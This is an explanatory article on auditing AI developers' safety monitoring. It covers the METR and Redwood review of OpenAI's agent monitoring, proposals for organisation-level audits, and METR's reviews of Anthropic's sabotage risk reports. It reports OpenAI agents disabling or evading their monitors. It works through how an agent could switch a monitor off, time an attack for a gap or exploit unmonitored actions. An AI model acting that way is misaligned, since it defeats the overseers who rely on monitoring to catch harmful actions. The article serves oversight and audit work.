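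OpenAI is still investigating whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The answer matters for judging the models, but a gap in monitoring can invalidate a security claim whatever caused it. Suppose the coding agent attacks once, at a random time in a 90-day deployment, and the monitor is off for one day. If an attack on that day is certain to succeed undetected, the gap alone creates a 1.1% chance of harm, which is more than the company's whole allowance. The chance could be higher if the agent can switch the monitor off itself, because it can then time its attack for the gap.

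As a low-effort precaution, the company can compare the agent's record of its actions with the monitor's record of what it has checked. It can run this comparison every few minutes on a machine the agent can't change, and pause the agent automatically when the records differ.

### METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research examined this kind of gap at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They wanted to estimate how much of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and to determine whether the agents could in principle disable or avoid the monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and did not let them take the devices it issued to them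 off the premises.

METR and Redwood found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or other restrictions. OpenAI told them it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* also reports the researchers' estimate that, for GPT-5.5 and models at least as powerful, OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75–94% of what internal agents did. In the earlier coding agent example with the more careful reviewers, an attack got past them and the monitor 16% of the time. If attacks are equally common among monitored and unmonitored actions, that figure rises to 21% when the monitor covers 94% of actions and to 37% when it covers 75%. An agent that knew which actions the monitor didn't cover would get through every time, unless an auditor found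 the attack later.

METR and Redwood's findings describe OpenAI's monitoring on and before 21 July, two days after the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, and it had launched new models by the time they published their summary on 22 October. The findings are therefore good evidence about monitoring in July but much weaker evidence about monitoring in October.

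Readers also get much less information than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expect greater transparency in future.

### Evidence about the organisation

A test of the coding agent can't show that the company will follow the procedure under pressure. A manager might raise the monitor's threshold before an important release, or the person on call might ignore an alert. The company might also have run three control evaluations and published only the best one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a developer's safety practices as a whole, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. METR (2025) similarly proposed assessing the risk of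 losing control of AI for each company rather than each model.

Evidence about an organisation, such as policies and interviews, is easier to polish than attack results, and even a conscientious company can have a monitor that misses most attacks. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Such evidence therefore can't replace a red team, but it is the only basis for applying the results of a four-week test to three months of use.

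They propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. To check the claim about the coding agent, auditors would need to see at least:

- the agent's and the monitor's logs for the same period;
- the results of every control evaluation, including any that the company abandoned or repeated;
- a history of changes to permissions and monitor settings, with the names of the people who approved them;
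- the reviewers' rotas and queue lengths;
- a record of what people did after each serious alert.

They should also be able to interview reviewers without a manager in the room. A log can show that a reviewer approved an action in 20 seconds, but they may learn only from her that her team had 300 more actions waiting.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. Current audits reach the first level at best, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor's conclusion therefore still depends partly on the company's honesty.

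AI companies have begun to offer assessors deeper access, but the companies set the terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

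Apollo's team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim will be difficult to assess until OpenAI establishes why its agents disabled their monitors in the October incidents. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better for readers than those of the summer review.

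Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk, mainly to check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, whereas the researchers at OpenAI examined how the monitoring worked in practice. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both the redacted and the unredacted drafts and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had specified which future models the conclusion would cover, so that readers could tell when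 it no longer applied.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read an unredacted version and thought Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some parts would have benefited from more analysis. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR's main concerns included undetected misaligned behaviour and the possibility that test awareness had weakened the alignment assessment. Access to an unredacted report doesn't solve either problem, because Anthropic can't show reviewers behaviour it has failed to detect.

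METR's latest review, from May 2026, covers a different section of Anthropic's February risk report, the one on whether Anthropic's models could automate AI research. METR doubted the survey evidence because it had found in its own research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

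Anthropic's August report covers events only up to 15 July. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2 updated its earlier risk assessment. Outsiders including AISI and METR tested the new model before release, but testing a model doesn't check the developer's whole argument that the risk is low.
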